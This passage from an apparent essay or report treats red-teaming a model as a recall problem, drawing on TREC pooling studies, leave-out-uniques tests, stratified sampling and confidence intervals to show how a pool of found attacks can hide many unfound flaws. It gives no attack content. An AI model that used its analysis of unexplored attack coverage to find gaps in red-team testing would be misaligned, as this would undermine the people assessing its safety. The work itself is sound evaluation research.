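If the sum of the qₜ grows without limit, the right-hand side shrinks to zero and the flaw is certain to be repaired eventually. This can happen even if the chances decline from round to round, as long as they do not decline too fast. If the chance is 1/t in each round from the second onwards, the probability that the flaw survives to round n is 1/n, which goes to zero. If the chance is 1/t², the flaw has a 50 per cent chance of surviving for ever, even though the testers never stop looking for it.

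The lemma covers testers who learn from earlier rounds, because each qₜ may depend on what came before. That makes it better suited to red-teaming than methods that require independent draws. It also depends heavily on two other assumptions, that repairs work and that later changes to the model do not undo them. Majumdar and Chavan cite evidence that further training can weaken a model's safeguards, so the second assumption cannot be taken for granted. They can relax the first. If a repair succeeds with probability r after discovery, the chance of removing the flaw in each round is the chance of discovering it times r, so removal takes longer.

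Majumdar and Chavan also bound the time needed to close a finite set of N attacks, each with a chance of at least ε of being discovered in every round while it remains open. After ln(N/δ)/ε rounds, the probability that any attack still works is at most δ. With 1,000 attacks, a 1 per cent chance of discovering each one per round and δ set at 5 per cent, 991 rounds are enough. Repairs that cover whole families of attacks greatly reduce the number of rounds. If testers find one attack at random per round, including ones already repaired, they need about 7,500 rounds on average to repair 1,000 attacks one by one. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and one repair closes a whole family, they need about 29 rounds on average.

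Majumdar and Chavan show, however, that when the set of possible attacks is infinite, for instance because conversations can grow ever longer, each attack may be certain to be repaired eventually while at every moment some other attack remains open for an attacker to use.

Several kinds of contributor also have a clear role in the model. If the organisers choose one method of testing per round, the chance of finding a given flaw is the average of the methods' chances, weighted by how often each is used. A method that they use ever more rarely may contribute only a finite total over all rounds, so having the method is not enough. With finitely many methods, the total contribution of at least one must grow without limit for each flaw, though it can be a different method for different flaws. If several methods run in the same round, their chances cannot simply be added, because the result again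 depends on how their successes are related. Two methods that each find a flaw with probability 0.5 will together find it with probability 0.75 if they are independent, but only 0.5 if they always succeed and fail together.

Majumdar and Chavan take the chances of discovery as given, but a pool of successful attacks does not provide them for flaws that nobody has found. For the 500 flaws that neither team could reach, qₜ is zero in every round, so the sum never grows. The upper bound on the probability that they survive therefore stays at 1 as long as those two teams do the testing.

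## Experiments on TREC pools: removing and adding contributors

TREC keeps its runs and judgments, so researchers can repeat an old evaluation with different contributors. They can remove a contributor and see how the scores change, or add a newer system and ask assessors to judge any documents it retrieves that were not in the original judgments. These experiments don't estimate the total number of relevant documents, so they don't require the assumptions behind the overlap estimate.

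### The leave-out-uniques test

A system that did not contribute to a pool may retrieve relevant documents that nobody judged, and it gets no credit for them. In 1998 Justin Zobel, in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, examined whether TREC's measurements were fair despite such gaps. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, call Zobel's method the leave-out-uniques test. It treats each contributor in turn as if it had stayed away:

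1. Score the run with the full set of judgments.
2. Find the relevant documents that only this run brought into the pool, and delete them from the judgments.
3. Score the run again.
4. Do the same for every other run and average the differences.

The usual score in these tests is average precision. Let R be the number of known relevant documents for a topic, let G(i) be 1 if the document at rank i is relevant and 0 if it is not, and let P(i) be the precision of the top i documents. Then

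AP = (1/R) × Σ G(i) P(i),

and a run's overall score is the mean over all topics. Suppose a topic has four known relevant documents and a run retrieves two of them, at ranks 1 and 3. Its average precision is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If no other run brought in the document at rank 3, deleting it leaves three known relevant documents, of which the run has one, and the score falls to 0.33. That is a drop of 20 per cent.

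The drops were much smaller on real pools, where Zobel found averages of 0.5 per cent for the TREC-5 collection and 2.2 per cent for TREC-3. These averages may understate the effect of leaving out a contributor, because research groups tend to submit several versions of one system. If two versions add the same document to the pool, it stays there when one version is left out. Buckley and colleagues prefer a stricter test that leaves out all of a group's runs together. It gave average differences of 0.8 per cent for the main TREC-8 collection and 1.1 per cent for a TREC-9 web collection. Scores change by about that much when different assessors judge the documents, so TREC considered these collections safe to reuse. The average differences were larger for some cross-language collections, at 6.3 and 8.0 per cent, because few groups had taken part in some of the languages.

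### How a pool can miss half the documents and still rank systems correctly

Zobel also estimated how many relevant documents the pools had missed by measuring how quickly new ones appeared as the pools got deeper and extending that trend beyond the pool depth. Carterette, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2010) summarise the result in *Measuring the Reusability of Test Collections*: pooling could miss up to half of the relevant documents without seriously affecting the order of the systems. The estimate is an extrapolation, and it provides little information about relevant documents that every contributing system would have ranked very low.

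According to a NIST lecture slide on Zobel's study and an earlier study by Donna Harman, the order survived because the additional relevant documents were spread roughly evenly across systems, although they were concentrated in certain topics.

Suppose a topic has 200 known relevant documents and another 200 relevant documents that nobody has judged. System A retrieves 120 of the known ones and system B retrieves 100, so their measured recall is 60 and 50 per cent. If A also retrieves 40 of the unjudged ones and B retrieves 35, their true recall is 40 and 34 per cent. Both measured figures are about one and a half times the true ones, but A is still ahead. If B instead retrieves 90 of the unjudged documents, its true recall is 48 per cent and B is ahead. The number of unjudged documents is the same in both cases, so whether the measured ranking is right depends on how many of them each system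 retrieves.

*Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) tested this on TREC-8. Of the 4,728 known relevant documents, 1,131 had entered the pool only through manual runs, in which a person helps with the search, for instance by rewording queries or reading results. Voorhees et al. deleted these documents from the judgments, then added whatever a set of other automatic runs could find. The automatic runs recovered fewer than 100 of the deleted documents, which left about a fifth of the known relevant documents missing from the judgments.

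The order of the systems hardly changed. Voorhees and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. For average precision, τ was 0.98, so roughly one pair of systems in a hundred changed places. The manual runs were so much better than the rest that they stayed ahead on the shared documents alone. The automatic runs lost almost nothing because no automatic run in the original pool had ranked any of the deleted documents in its top 100.

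A ranking of red teams could be equally robust. If the strongest teams find more of both the easy and the hard flaws, deleting the hard ones leaves the teams in the same order, and an organiser who saw only that order could not tell that any flaws were missing.

### One unusual run

Zobel warned that a pool might treat a very different system unfairly, but the large collections of the 1990s had pools deep enough to prevent much harm. Buckley and colleagues studied AQUAINT, a larger collection with a shallower pool. TREC built it in 2005 from about a million news stories, roughly twice as many documents as in the older collection that had used the same 50 topics. NIST pooled 50 runs to a depth of 55, whereas the older pools had gone to at least 100. NIST still expected a good pool because the runs were unusually varied, several involved human searchers, and simulated pools of depth 50 had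 worked well on earlier collections.

One of the runs came from Sabir Research, the company of the study's first author, Chris Buckley. Its system used the relevance judgments that assessors had already made for these topics in the older collection. For each topic, it took the 250 terms that occurred most often in the relevant documents, adjusted their weights until they separated relevant from irrelevant documents, and then searched the new collection. Its queries therefore depended much less than usual on the wording of the topic.

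The automatic run had a mean average precision of 0.266, slightly above the median. But it had put 2,750 documents into the pool, and about 405 of them were relevant documents that no other run had contributed. No run in the history of TREC's main collections had a higher proportion of such documents. Earlier runs that found unique relevant documents on that scale were manual and usually among the best of their year.

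When Buckley and colleagues deleted the unique documents, the Sabir run's score fell to 0.202, which they report as a 23 per cent drop. The next largest drop was 12 per cent, for a manual run from the University of Maryland that was also the best in the pool. Every other run lost 8 per cent or less, and the average drop was 3.2 per cent. If that average covers all 50 runs, the other 49 averaged about 2.8 per cent. Without the Sabir run, the test would have produced a reassuring figure even though the pool lacked at least 405 relevant documents.

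### Title words and a crowded pool

Buckley and colleagues looked for what set the missing documents apart and found it in the words of the topic titles. They defined a measure called titlestat. For each word in a topic's title, take the share of a set of documents that contain it, then average over the title's words and over the topics. If a title has two words, and nine out of ten relevant documents contain the first and five contain the second, the value for that topic is 0.7. (For a word so rare that fewer documents in the whole collection contain it than the set holds, the share is taken of that smaller number.)

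The relevant documents had a titlestat of 0.588 in the older collection and 0.719 in AQUAINT, where it was higher for 48 of the 50 topics. The Sabir run's unique relevant documents had a titlestat of only 0.530. The collections differed in other ways, including their assessors and kinds of document, but Buckley and colleagues thought these differences unlikely to explain the gap. Some of the older documents were longer, for example, which should have made title words more common in that collection. The most likely explanation was that the pool had missed many relevant AQUAINT documents with few title words.

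The cause is a fixed pool depth combined with a growing collection. Most search systems rank documents containing the title words first. Suppose 40 documents contain all the title words for a topic. A system that lists them first still has 15 places left in its top 55 for documents that use other vocabulary. If the collection becomes ten times larger and 400 documents contain those words, they can take all 55 places in the same system's ranking, and relevant documents that use other vocabulary no longer enter the pool.

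The AQUAINT runs fit this account. At rank 55, where the pool stopped, retrieved documents still contained many title words and were still fairly likely to be relevant. In the older collection, both figures had fallen steeply by that rank. The increase in titlestat was also unrelated to how many relevant documents a topic had, so choosing narrow topics would not necessarily have prevented it. Buckley and colleagues conclude that no fixed pool depth is sufficient in general and that larger collections need deeper pools.

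A cap on each red team's submissions could have the same effect. If each team submits the 50 attacks it is most confident in, and a popular technique has hundreds of working variants, that technique can fill every team's quota. Merging the variants afterwards will reduce them to a few distinct flaws, but it can't recover the less familiar attacks the teams left out.

One remedy is to choose more selectively which documents to judge. In move-to-front pooling, which Gordon Cormack and colleagues proposed in 1998, all runs start with equal priority. The assessor reads the highest-ranked unjudged document from a run with top priority. If the document is relevant, the run keeps top priority; otherwise its priority falls. In Buckley and colleagues' test, with as many judgments as a pool of depth 50 would need, the method recovered 79 per cent of the relevant documents in the official pool and only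 48 per cent of the irrelevant ones.

They estimated that this saving would let assessors reach a depth of about 200 with the effort normally needed for 100. That is still too shallow for a very large collection. In two web collections of 25 million pages, titlestat was still above 0.75 at rank 200 and about 0.68 at rank 1,000. Later methods choose which run to judge from next, balancing the run that looks most likely to yield relevant documents against trying others. According to slides from CLEF, a European counterpart of TREC, TREC first built a collection this way in 2017. These methods also save judgments, but favoring the runs that yield the most relevant documents can make a pool less fair, as Voorhees's example of the run with 98 relevant documents shows.

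### A bias that every contributor shares

The two web collections came from TREC's terabyte track in 2004 and 2005. The track's organisers had expected pooling to fail at that size and were puzzled when they found no obvious flaws. Buckley and colleagues compared the collections with others.

| Collection | Documents | Share of pool judged relevant | Average drop in the test | Titlestat of relevant documents |
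|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8, mostly news | 528,155 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 0.688 |
| TREC-8, small web | 250,000 | 4.8% | 1.8% | 0.850 |
| AQUAINT | 1,033,461 | 17.4% | 3.2% | 0.719 |
| Terabyte 2004 | 25,000,000 | 18.3% | 9.6% | 0.889 |
| Terabyte 2005 | 25,000,000 | 23.0% | 3.9% | 0.898 |

The average of 9.6 per cent for 2004 was a reason for caution, and one run lost 45.5 per cent. But scores were low in the track's first year, so small absolute changes produced large percentage changes. In 2005 the average fell to 3.9 per cent, little more than AQUAINT's. A second measure, designed for incomplete judgments, also ranked the systems in almost the same order as average precision did.

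Buckley and colleagues attribute these reassuring results to the similarity of the runs. The track required each group to submit a run that searched with only the topic title, and many groups worked on speed instead of new ways of searching. Nearly every run therefore favoured documents with title words. Leaving out one run removed a few such documents, most of which another run had also found. It could not reveal the relevant documents without title words, because no run had added them to the pool.

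The leave-out-uniques test measures how much each contributor differs from the others. Documents that every contributor misses are absent from the judgments both before and after the deletion, so they don't affect the size of the drop. If all the runs are identical, no contributor has any unique finds and the drop is zero, whether the pool contains all the relevant documents or one in a thousand. The overlap estimate fails in the same way when contributors are dependent.

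Buckley and colleagues admit that their evidence against the terabyte collections is circumstantial. No submitted run exposed missing relevant documents as Sabir's had in AQUAINT, and a high titlestat proves little by itself. The small TREC-8 web collection also had a high titlestat, 0.850, so they tested it by building a Sabir-style run from the news judgments on the same topics. An assessor read the first 15 unjudged documents for each topic and found, on average, fewer than one new relevant document per topic. This is better evidence of a sound pool than a small drop in a run's score when its contributions are removed, because the added system was designed to search differently from the original contributors.

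The bias does limited damage to comparisons. Systems that contributed to a biased pool should still be comparable with each other. Missing judgments can only lower a new system's score, so if it beats the published results anyway, the improvement is valid. The system most likely to be underrated is one that finds relevant documents without relying on the title words, and its developers may abandon a good idea because of the low score.

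### Scores that depend on the unknown total

Some scores suffer more from missing documents than others. Lu, Moffat and Culpepper, in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics*, divide them into two families. Recall-based scores compare a run with the best possible result for the topic. Average precision belongs to this family because it divides by R, the number of relevant documents. So does NDCG, which gives more credit to relevant documents near the top and divides the total by what a perfect ranking would earn. Utility-based scores measure what a user gets from the list, whatever else the collection contains. An example is rank-biased precision,

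RBP = (1 − p) × Σ G(i) p<sup>i−1</sup>,

where p is the probability that a user who has read one document goes on to the next. R does not appear in it. If assessors have read every document in the part of the run that counts, further judgments elsewhere can't change the score. They can still change average precision, since each newly discovered relevant document increases R.

Lu and colleagues left out one group at a time on a newswire collection and on ClueWeb, a newer and much larger web collection with shallow pools. On newswire, average precision fell by 4.4 per cent and RBP, with p at 0.8, by 3.1 per cent. On the 2009 ClueWeb topics, the drops were 48.8 and 40.5 per cent, and a run moved by an average of almost ten places under average precision and almost eight under RBP. Average precision, the recall-based score, fell more, but a system loses credit for its unique finds under either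 score when its group is left out.

The difference was clearer when Lu and colleagues kept all the contributors and varied how far down the rankings they scored. They pooled the 2010 ClueWeb runs to a depth of 10, noted which pairs of systems differed significantly at that depth, and then used the same judgments to score the runs down to rank 1,000. Under RBP, 98 per cent of the differences held and none reversed. Under average precision, 78 per cent held and 2 per cent reversed. Under the Q-measure, another recall-based score, 72 per cent held and 7 per cent reversed. With p set to 0.95, which models users who read much further, only 80 per cent held under RBP, so some of its advantage comes from giving little weight to the lower ranks.

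RBP also puts bounds on the true score, which must lie between the score with every unjudged document counted as irrelevant and the score with every one counted as relevant. With the 2010 topics pooled to a depth of 20, the average score at p = 0.8 was 0.332 and could have been at most 0.005 higher. At p = 0.95, it was 0.266 and could have been up to 0.189 higher.

The same distinction applies to red teams. The share of the pool's flaws that a team found is a recall-based score, so it falls whenever someone else adds a new one to the pool. The number of distinct flaws found in a team's first 20 attacks is closer to a utility-based score, and it doesn't change when others find more.

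### New kinds of system

From the late 2010s, neural search systems gave researchers a natural test of old pools. Traditional systems mostly match words, while neural systems can match a query to a document that expresses the same idea in other words. If neural systems retrieve relevant documents that the older systems could not, the old judgments will undervalue the neural systems.

Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, simulated this with a 2019 TREC track whose document-search task had received 27 neural and 11 traditional runs. They built pools of depth 10 from a random half of the traditional runs, keeping runs from the same participating group together, and used the judgments to score all the remaining runs. They did the same with half of the neural runs, repeated each procedure ten times, and compared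 the resulting rankings with those from the full pool.

| Runs in the pool | Score | τ among traditional systems | τ among neural systems | τ among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | NDCG, top ten | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Neural | NDCG, top ten | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Traditional | Reciprocal rank | 0.44 | −0.12 | −0.19 |
| Neural | Reciprocal rank | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

Reciprocal rank is one divided by the rank of the first relevant document. By this measure, the traditional pools ranked the neural systems no better than chance. Reciprocal rank doesn't depend on the total number of relevant documents, but it did far worse here than NDCG, which does. The advantage that Lu and colleagues found for utility-based scores therefore disappears when the missing judgments are at the top of a new system's list. If a system's first document is relevant but unjudged, its reciprocal rank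 can drop from 1 to 0.5 or lower.

Part of the damage may come from the size of the pools. The traditional pools drew on five or six runs, half of the 11 available, while the neural pools drew on 13 or 14 of 27. The traditional pools were also unreliable for ranking other traditional systems by reciprocal rank, where τ was only 0.44. Yilmaz and colleagues concede that more numerous and more varied runs might have produced better pools. But size can't explain everything, because results for the two kinds of system differed so much on the same traditional pools.

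Two years later Voorhees and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about TREC-8. They ran three neural systems and two versions of a traditional one on the 1999 collection, and pooled their top 50 documents with those of 52 old runs that TREC had never judged. The new pools contained 3,842 documents that nobody had read. Assessors found 158 of them relevant, about 4 per cent, and none for 18 of the 50 topics. Adding the new judgments left the ranking of 134 runs almost identical, with τ above 0.99. Rankings on individual topics could still shift. On one topic with 28 known relevant documents, assessors found four more and a neural run rose 53 places, although its average precision rose only from 0.002 to 0.019.

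Voorhees and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the quality of the pools. The TREC-8 pools drew on 71 runs to a depth of 100, including strong manual runs, while Yilmaz and colleagues simulated shallow pools from a handful of automatic runs. Both results are consistent with the view that a neural system's score suffers when the original pool is shallow and built from a few similar runs.

Stronger neural systems might have found more relevant documents in the rejudging. Voorhees and colleagues had trained theirs on other data and did not tune them for TREC-8, and two of the three ranked below the plain traditional baseline. But a system would disrupt the ranking only if it retrieved many unknown relevant documents and placed them above most of the known ones. Voorhees and colleagues think this unlikely but say that only judging the whole collection could rule it out. The 158 documents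 do not refute Zobel's extrapolation either, because the assessors read only the documents these runs had ranked in their top 50.

Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections*, studied conversational search, in which each question depends on what came before. They left out one team at a time on two TREC collections and counted the documents that would have gone unjudged. The average was about 19 in a 2023 collection with 28 systems and about 8 in a 2022 collection with 38. The number grew as conversations went on, and they conclude that the collections become less reusable in later turns. But the number of missing relevant documents fell in later turns, and the rankings came closer to those from the full pool. The growing differences between systems were mainly in which irrelevant documents they retrieved. The conclusion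 may still hold for better systems in future, but a count of unjudged documents doesn't establish it.

### Judging what newcomers bring

When nobody has judged a newcomer's documents, an evaluator can at least state the uncertainty. Carterette and colleagues estimate for each unjudged document i a probability p<sub>i</sub> that it is relevant. The variance of the precision of the top k documents is then

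(1/k²) × Σ p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>).

Suppose a new system's top ten contains four known relevant documents, two known irrelevant ones and four unjudged ones, each with a 30 per cent chance of being relevant. Its expected precision is 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.09. A wide interval means that more judgments are needed. However, the probabilities come from a model trained on already judged documents, using features such as similarity to those documents. The model could underestimate the relevance of the kind of document that the pool lacks, like those from the Sabir run.

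The alternative is to have a language model judge the new documents. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues found that this can create a new unfairness when people have judged the rest of the pool. GPT-3.5 called documents relevant more readily than people did, and the more of a new system's documents it judged, the further that system moved from its proper place in the ranking. Having GPT-3.5 judge the entire pool worked better, and the resulting rankings correlated with the human ones at a τ of up to 0.86 on one collection and 0.90 on the other. New systems stayed closer to their proper places when Llama 3.1 filled the gaps, but this result is hard to interpret because, with a comparable prompt, Llama's agreement with human assessors on the 2023 pool was close to chance (a kappa of 0.02, against 0.24 for GPT-3.5, where 1 is perfect agreement).

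*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* avoids the mixture by using one model, GPT-4.1, to judge every document. It covers 11 search systems on four datasets. Leaving out each family of systems in turn, and counting the documents only that family had contributed as irrelevant, put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order. Ten of those pairs were on a dataset about COVID-19, and none were on a dataset of general questions. Judging the left-out documents necessarily removed all 19 errors, because the reference ranking came from the same model's judgments of the complete pool.

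Comparison with human judgments is a harder test. The model's judgments and the human assessors' gave the same order for 78 per cent of pairs of systems on the COVID-19 dataset and 91 per cent on the general questions, as scored by NDCG on the top ten results. Recall scores were 17 to 39 per cent lower under the model's judgments, because its criterion for relevance was broader and its total of relevant documents therefore larger. The drop was roughly the same for all the systems, so their order changed little.

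### A worked test on a pool of attacks

Suppose four red teams attack the same model with the same list of forbidden behaviours and the same number of tries. After the organisers merge duplicates, the pool holds 50 distinct flaws, 44 of which were each found by at least two teams. The organisers score each team by its share of the pool, then remove from the pool the flaws that only that team found and score it again.

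| Team | Flaws found | Unique finds | Share of pool | Share without unique finds | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 2 | 32/50 = 64.0% | 30/48 = 62.5% | 2.3% |
| B | 28 | 1 | 28/50 = 56.0% | 27/49 = 55.1% | 1.6% |
| C | 25 | 2 | 25/50 = 50.0% | 23/48 = 47.9% | 4.2% |
| D | 20 | 1 | 20/50 = 40.0% | 19/49 = 38.8% | 3.1% |

The average drop is 2.8 per cent, about what it would have been for AQUAINT without the Sabir run. The order of the teams stays the same whichever one the organisers leave out. If any of these teams had not contributed to the pool and had been scored later, its score would still have been fair.

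This test is meaningful only if the organisers leave out whole teams rather than single entries. If team A had entered the same attacks under two names, neither entry would have had any unique finds, and leaving out one would have produced no drop. Teams that run the same attack software present a similar problem, so it would be safer to leave them out together.

Suppose that all four teams used only short exchanges in English. The model might have 52 flaws, or it might have 500, most of which appear only in long conversations. The table would be the same in both cases. The Chao bound would not help either, because it adds less than one flaw to the 50 if 34 of them were each found by exactly two teams.

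A fifth team, E, tries long conversations and finds 40 flaws. At least two teams had already found ten of these, and the other 30 are new. E has found only 20 per cent of the 50 flaws in the old pool and comes last. Once the organisers add its finds, the pool holds 80 flaws and E comes first with 50 per cent. Team A's share falls from 64 to 40 per cent, although it has still found 32 flaws. Leaving out E's unique finds now cuts E's share from 50 to 20 per cent, a drop of 60 per cent, and the average drop for the five teams rises to 15 per cent.

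That large drop shows that the original pool lacked at least 30 flaws, provided that E's finds are real and distinct. The organisers would need to check them by hand first, because a lenient judge's mistakes or unmerged variants of one flaw would also appear on E's list alone and produce the same drop.

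## Sampling studies: measuring recall outside the pool

The organisers in that example learned that 30 flaws were missing only because team E happened to search differently. Evaluators can check a pool of documents more dependably because the collection is a finite list, which statisticians call a sampling frame. They can read a random sample of the documents that no system retrieved and estimate how many relevant ones remain. They don't have to assume that the contributors worked independently or that all documents were equally easy to find, because the evaluators set each document's chance of selection.

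### The STAIRS study

The best-known study of this kind is *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985). It tested STAIRS, an IBM full-text search program, on just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) that a company had assembled to defend itself in a lawsuit. According to *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996), the $237 million suit concerned delays and cost overruns in building San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit system.

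Two of the defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned them into queries and sent the lawyers copies of what they found. The lawyers rated each document and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. They had said they needed at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents, and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had met this standard.

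Blair and Maron then looked for what the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2 per cent of the collection was relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have needed to be very large. They sampled instead from parts of the unretrieved collection where they expected to find relevant documents. If a query had required the terms A, B, C and D, one part would be the documents that contained A, B and C but not D, and another would be those that contained A and B but neither C nor D. Four terms give 14 such sets, which do not overlap with each other or with the retrieved documents. The lawyers judged the samples without knowing that these were not ordinary search results.

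Blair and Maron calculated scores for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. On average, 79 per cent of the retrieved documents were relevant, but the searches found only 20 per cent of the relevant documents. Recall ranged from 2.8 to 78.7 per cent, and only one request reached the 75 per cent that the lawyers believed they had achieved on every request.

Apart from sampling error, even 20 per cent is a maximum, because the estimate leaves out any relevant documents in the parts of the collection that Blair and Maron did not sample. As a control, they drew documents at random from the whole collection and found no further relevant ones. This is weak evidence that the sampled parts contained nearly all the relevant documents, because a typical request had between 100 and 200 of them, according to Blair, and 200 documents drawn at random would therefore contain at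 most one on average.

The lawyers overestimated recall because they saw only what the searches had retrieved, and four-fifths of it was relevant. Blair cites Don Swanson's older observation that finding a lot on a subject creates the illusion that little remains hidden, which Swanson called the "fallacy of abundance." Red-teamers with a large pool of successful attacks could easily make the same mistake.

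Blair also warns that careless evaluators report high recall, because a system looks better when they find fewer of the documents it missed. Blair criticises a study of *Harvard Business Review* articles for measuring the recall of four search methods only against their combined results. This almost certainly overstated their recall, as any incomplete pool does.

### Weighting a sample

TREC's Legal Track, which began in 2006, studied the same problem on a larger scale. Its systems searched for documents that met simulated requests from lawyers to the other side in a lawsuit. The collection held about seven million documents that lawsuits against American tobacco companies had made public.

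Relevant documents were again too rare for a simple random sample. The track guidelines (TREC, 2007) give the example of 700 relevant documents among the seven million, with assessors who can judge 1,000. The sample will most likely contain no relevant documents, which gives an estimate of zero. If it contains one, the estimate is 7,000. Such estimates average 700 over many samples, but any single one is nearly useless.

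Stratified sampling reduces the problem. The evaluators divide the collection into groups, called strata, and sample more heavily where they expect more relevant documents. They then correct for the unequal sampling by weighting each judged document by the inverse of its chance of selection. If document d had a probability p(d) of selection, it counts as 1/p(d) documents, and the estimated number of relevant documents is

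R̂ = Σ 1/p(d),

where the sum covers the judged documents that turned out to be relevant. A relevant document adds 1/p(d) to the sum with probability p(d) and otherwise adds nothing, so its average contribution is exactly one.

Suppose two systems search a million documents, and the evaluators form three strata according to how many of the systems retrieved each document.

| Retrieved by | Documents | Judged | Weight | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
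|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems | 2,000 | 200 | 10 | 150 | 1,500 |
| One system | 18,000 | 600 | 30 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Neither system | 980,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 5 | 4,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,800 | | 255 | 9,400 |

The two systems together retrieved an estimated 4,500 of 9,400 relevant documents, a recall of 48 per cent. More than half of the estimated total comes from five sampled documents in the bottom stratum. Had the sample contained two instead of five, the estimated recall would be 70 per cent, and had it contained eight, 36 per cent. If the true average is five, about one sample in four will contain two or fewer, or eight or more. Errors of judgment matter just as much, because an assessor who wrongly judged one irrelevant document in 200 relevant would produce all five.

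If the sample contained no relevant documents, the estimated recall would be 100 per cent, but the evaluators could not conclude that nothing was missing. If 0.3 per cent of the documents in the stratum were relevant, a sample of 1,000 would still have a 5 per cent chance of containing none of them. At that rate, about 2,900 relevant documents would be missing from the pool, and recall would be about 60 per cent.

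The TREC guidelines describe traditional pooling as "an extreme variant of stratified sampling", in which documents in the pool are selected with probability one and all others with probability zero. Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues (2016) state in *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions* that weighted estimates are unbiased only if every item that would contribute to the result has some chance of selection. Pooling violates this condition, and weighting cannot correct for documents that had no chance of being selected.

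### What the Legal Track found outside its pools

By 2008 each run in the track's main task could contain up to 100,000 documents per topic, and the pools held between about 620,000 and 1.6 million. Oard, Hedin and colleagues (2008), in *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track*, describe how the organisers drew about 500 documents per topic for the assessors, most of whom were law students. A document that any run had ranked in its top five was certain to be judged. For the others, the chance was

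p(d) = 5/100,000 + C/h(d), up to a maximum of 1,

where h(d) is the best rank that any run gave the document, and the organisers set C so that the expected number of judgments matched what the assessors could manage.

The pools contained an estimated 82,403 relevant documents per topic on average. Lawyers had negotiated a search query for each topic, as opposing sides do in real cases, and these queries found an average of 24 per cent of the relevant documents, ranging from 0.1 to 88 per cent. Documents outside the pool still count as not relevant in these figures.

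To check that assumption, the organisers added to each pool 100,000 random documents that no run had submitted. About 1.3 per cent appeared relevant. If that rate held for all five to six million unsubmitted documents, each topic would have roughly 70,000 to 80,000 more relevant documents, nearly as many as the pool contained, and the true recall of the negotiated queries would be about half the reported figure.

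However, the rate of 1.3 per cent is uncertain because it comes from only a few dozen judgments per topic, and wrongly accepting one irrelevant document in a hundred would account for most of it. The track's assessors often disagreed. New assessors who rejudged documents from earlier years accepted only 66 of 116 that had counted as relevant, and 22 of 120 that had not. On one topic, the estimated number of relevant documents rose from 83 in 2007 to 36,821 in 2008. Oard and colleagues could not tell how much of such changes came from the assessors, from sampling error, or from different runs and deeper pools.

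A separate interactive task gave better evidence. It covered only three topics in 2008, but the organisers sampled the entire collection for each, including documents that no team had retrieved. One lawyer per topic decided what counted as relevant, answered the teams' questions and ruled on appeals against the assessors' judgments. The appeals should have corrected some of the assessors' errors.

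The organisers of this task merged the automatic runs from the main task into a single deep pool and scored it as if it were a team's submission. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) lists the pool's estimated recall on the three topics as 31, 40 and 35 per cent. If recall had been measured only against the pool's own judgments, it would have been 100 per cent on every topic. The organisers could discover the difference only because they had a list of the documents outside the pool.

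### How uncertain the estimates are

Webber's main concern was the margin of error around such estimates. One difficulty is that estimated recall tends to be too high. In Webber's example, a search retrieves 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. True recall is 25 per cent. Evaluators judge 100 documents from each group, so they should find about three relevant ones in the unretrieved sample. If they find only one, they will estimate recall at about 50 per cent, and if they find five, at about 17 per cent. Sampling error can therefore raise the estimate much more than it can lower it, and the estimate averages 31 per cent over many samples.

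TREC reported its official results with 95 per cent confidence intervals based on the normal distribution. In Webber's simulations of legal searches, such intervals contained the true recall only 86 per cent of the time. They are symmetrical although the uncertainty is not, and when a sample from a stratum contains no relevant documents, they are calculated as if the stratum certainly had none.

The method Webber recommends uses the sample from each stratum to calculate the probability of every possible number of relevant documents there. It then draws one number for each stratum according to these probabilities, calculates the recall, and repeats this 40,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95 per cent of the results. In the same simulations, it contained the true recall 95 per cent of the time.

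Webber's intervals were close to the official ones for two of the three topics in 2008. On the third, the merged pool had an estimated recall of 35 per cent, with an official interval of 11 to 58 per cent and a Webber interval of 19 to 58. The two methods' intervals differed more often for the 2009 results. For one team with an estimated recall of 87 per cent, the normal method gave an interval of 83 to 90 per cent, and Webber's gave 62 to 88. On another topic, the normal method gave the same team an upper limit of 107 per cent, although the team was known to have missed several relevant documents.

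These intervals are wide, and Webber expects them to stay wide for any large collection with few relevant documents and a limited budget. Methods with stronger assumptions can produce narrower intervals, but those assumptions are open to doubt. Webber mentions overlap estimates, which assume independent runs, and Zobel's extrapolation from the top of the rankings, which "requires some courage" at a depth of a million documents.

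### Declaring a search finished

The lawyers in the STAIRS study had to decide when they had found enough. TREC tested this decision directly in its Total Recall Track, which began in 2015 and aimed at recall as close to 100 per cent as practicable. A system submitted documents one at a time to a server, which immediately reported whether each was relevant, so the system could learn from every judgment (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2016, *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*).

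The organisers plotted recall against the number of documents submitted. They also reported recall after aR + b documents, where R is the number of relevant documents for the topic, a allows for some irrelevant documents per relevant one, and b is a fixed allowance. If a topic has 100 relevant documents, a is 2 and b is 100, the measure is a system's recall after 300 submissions.

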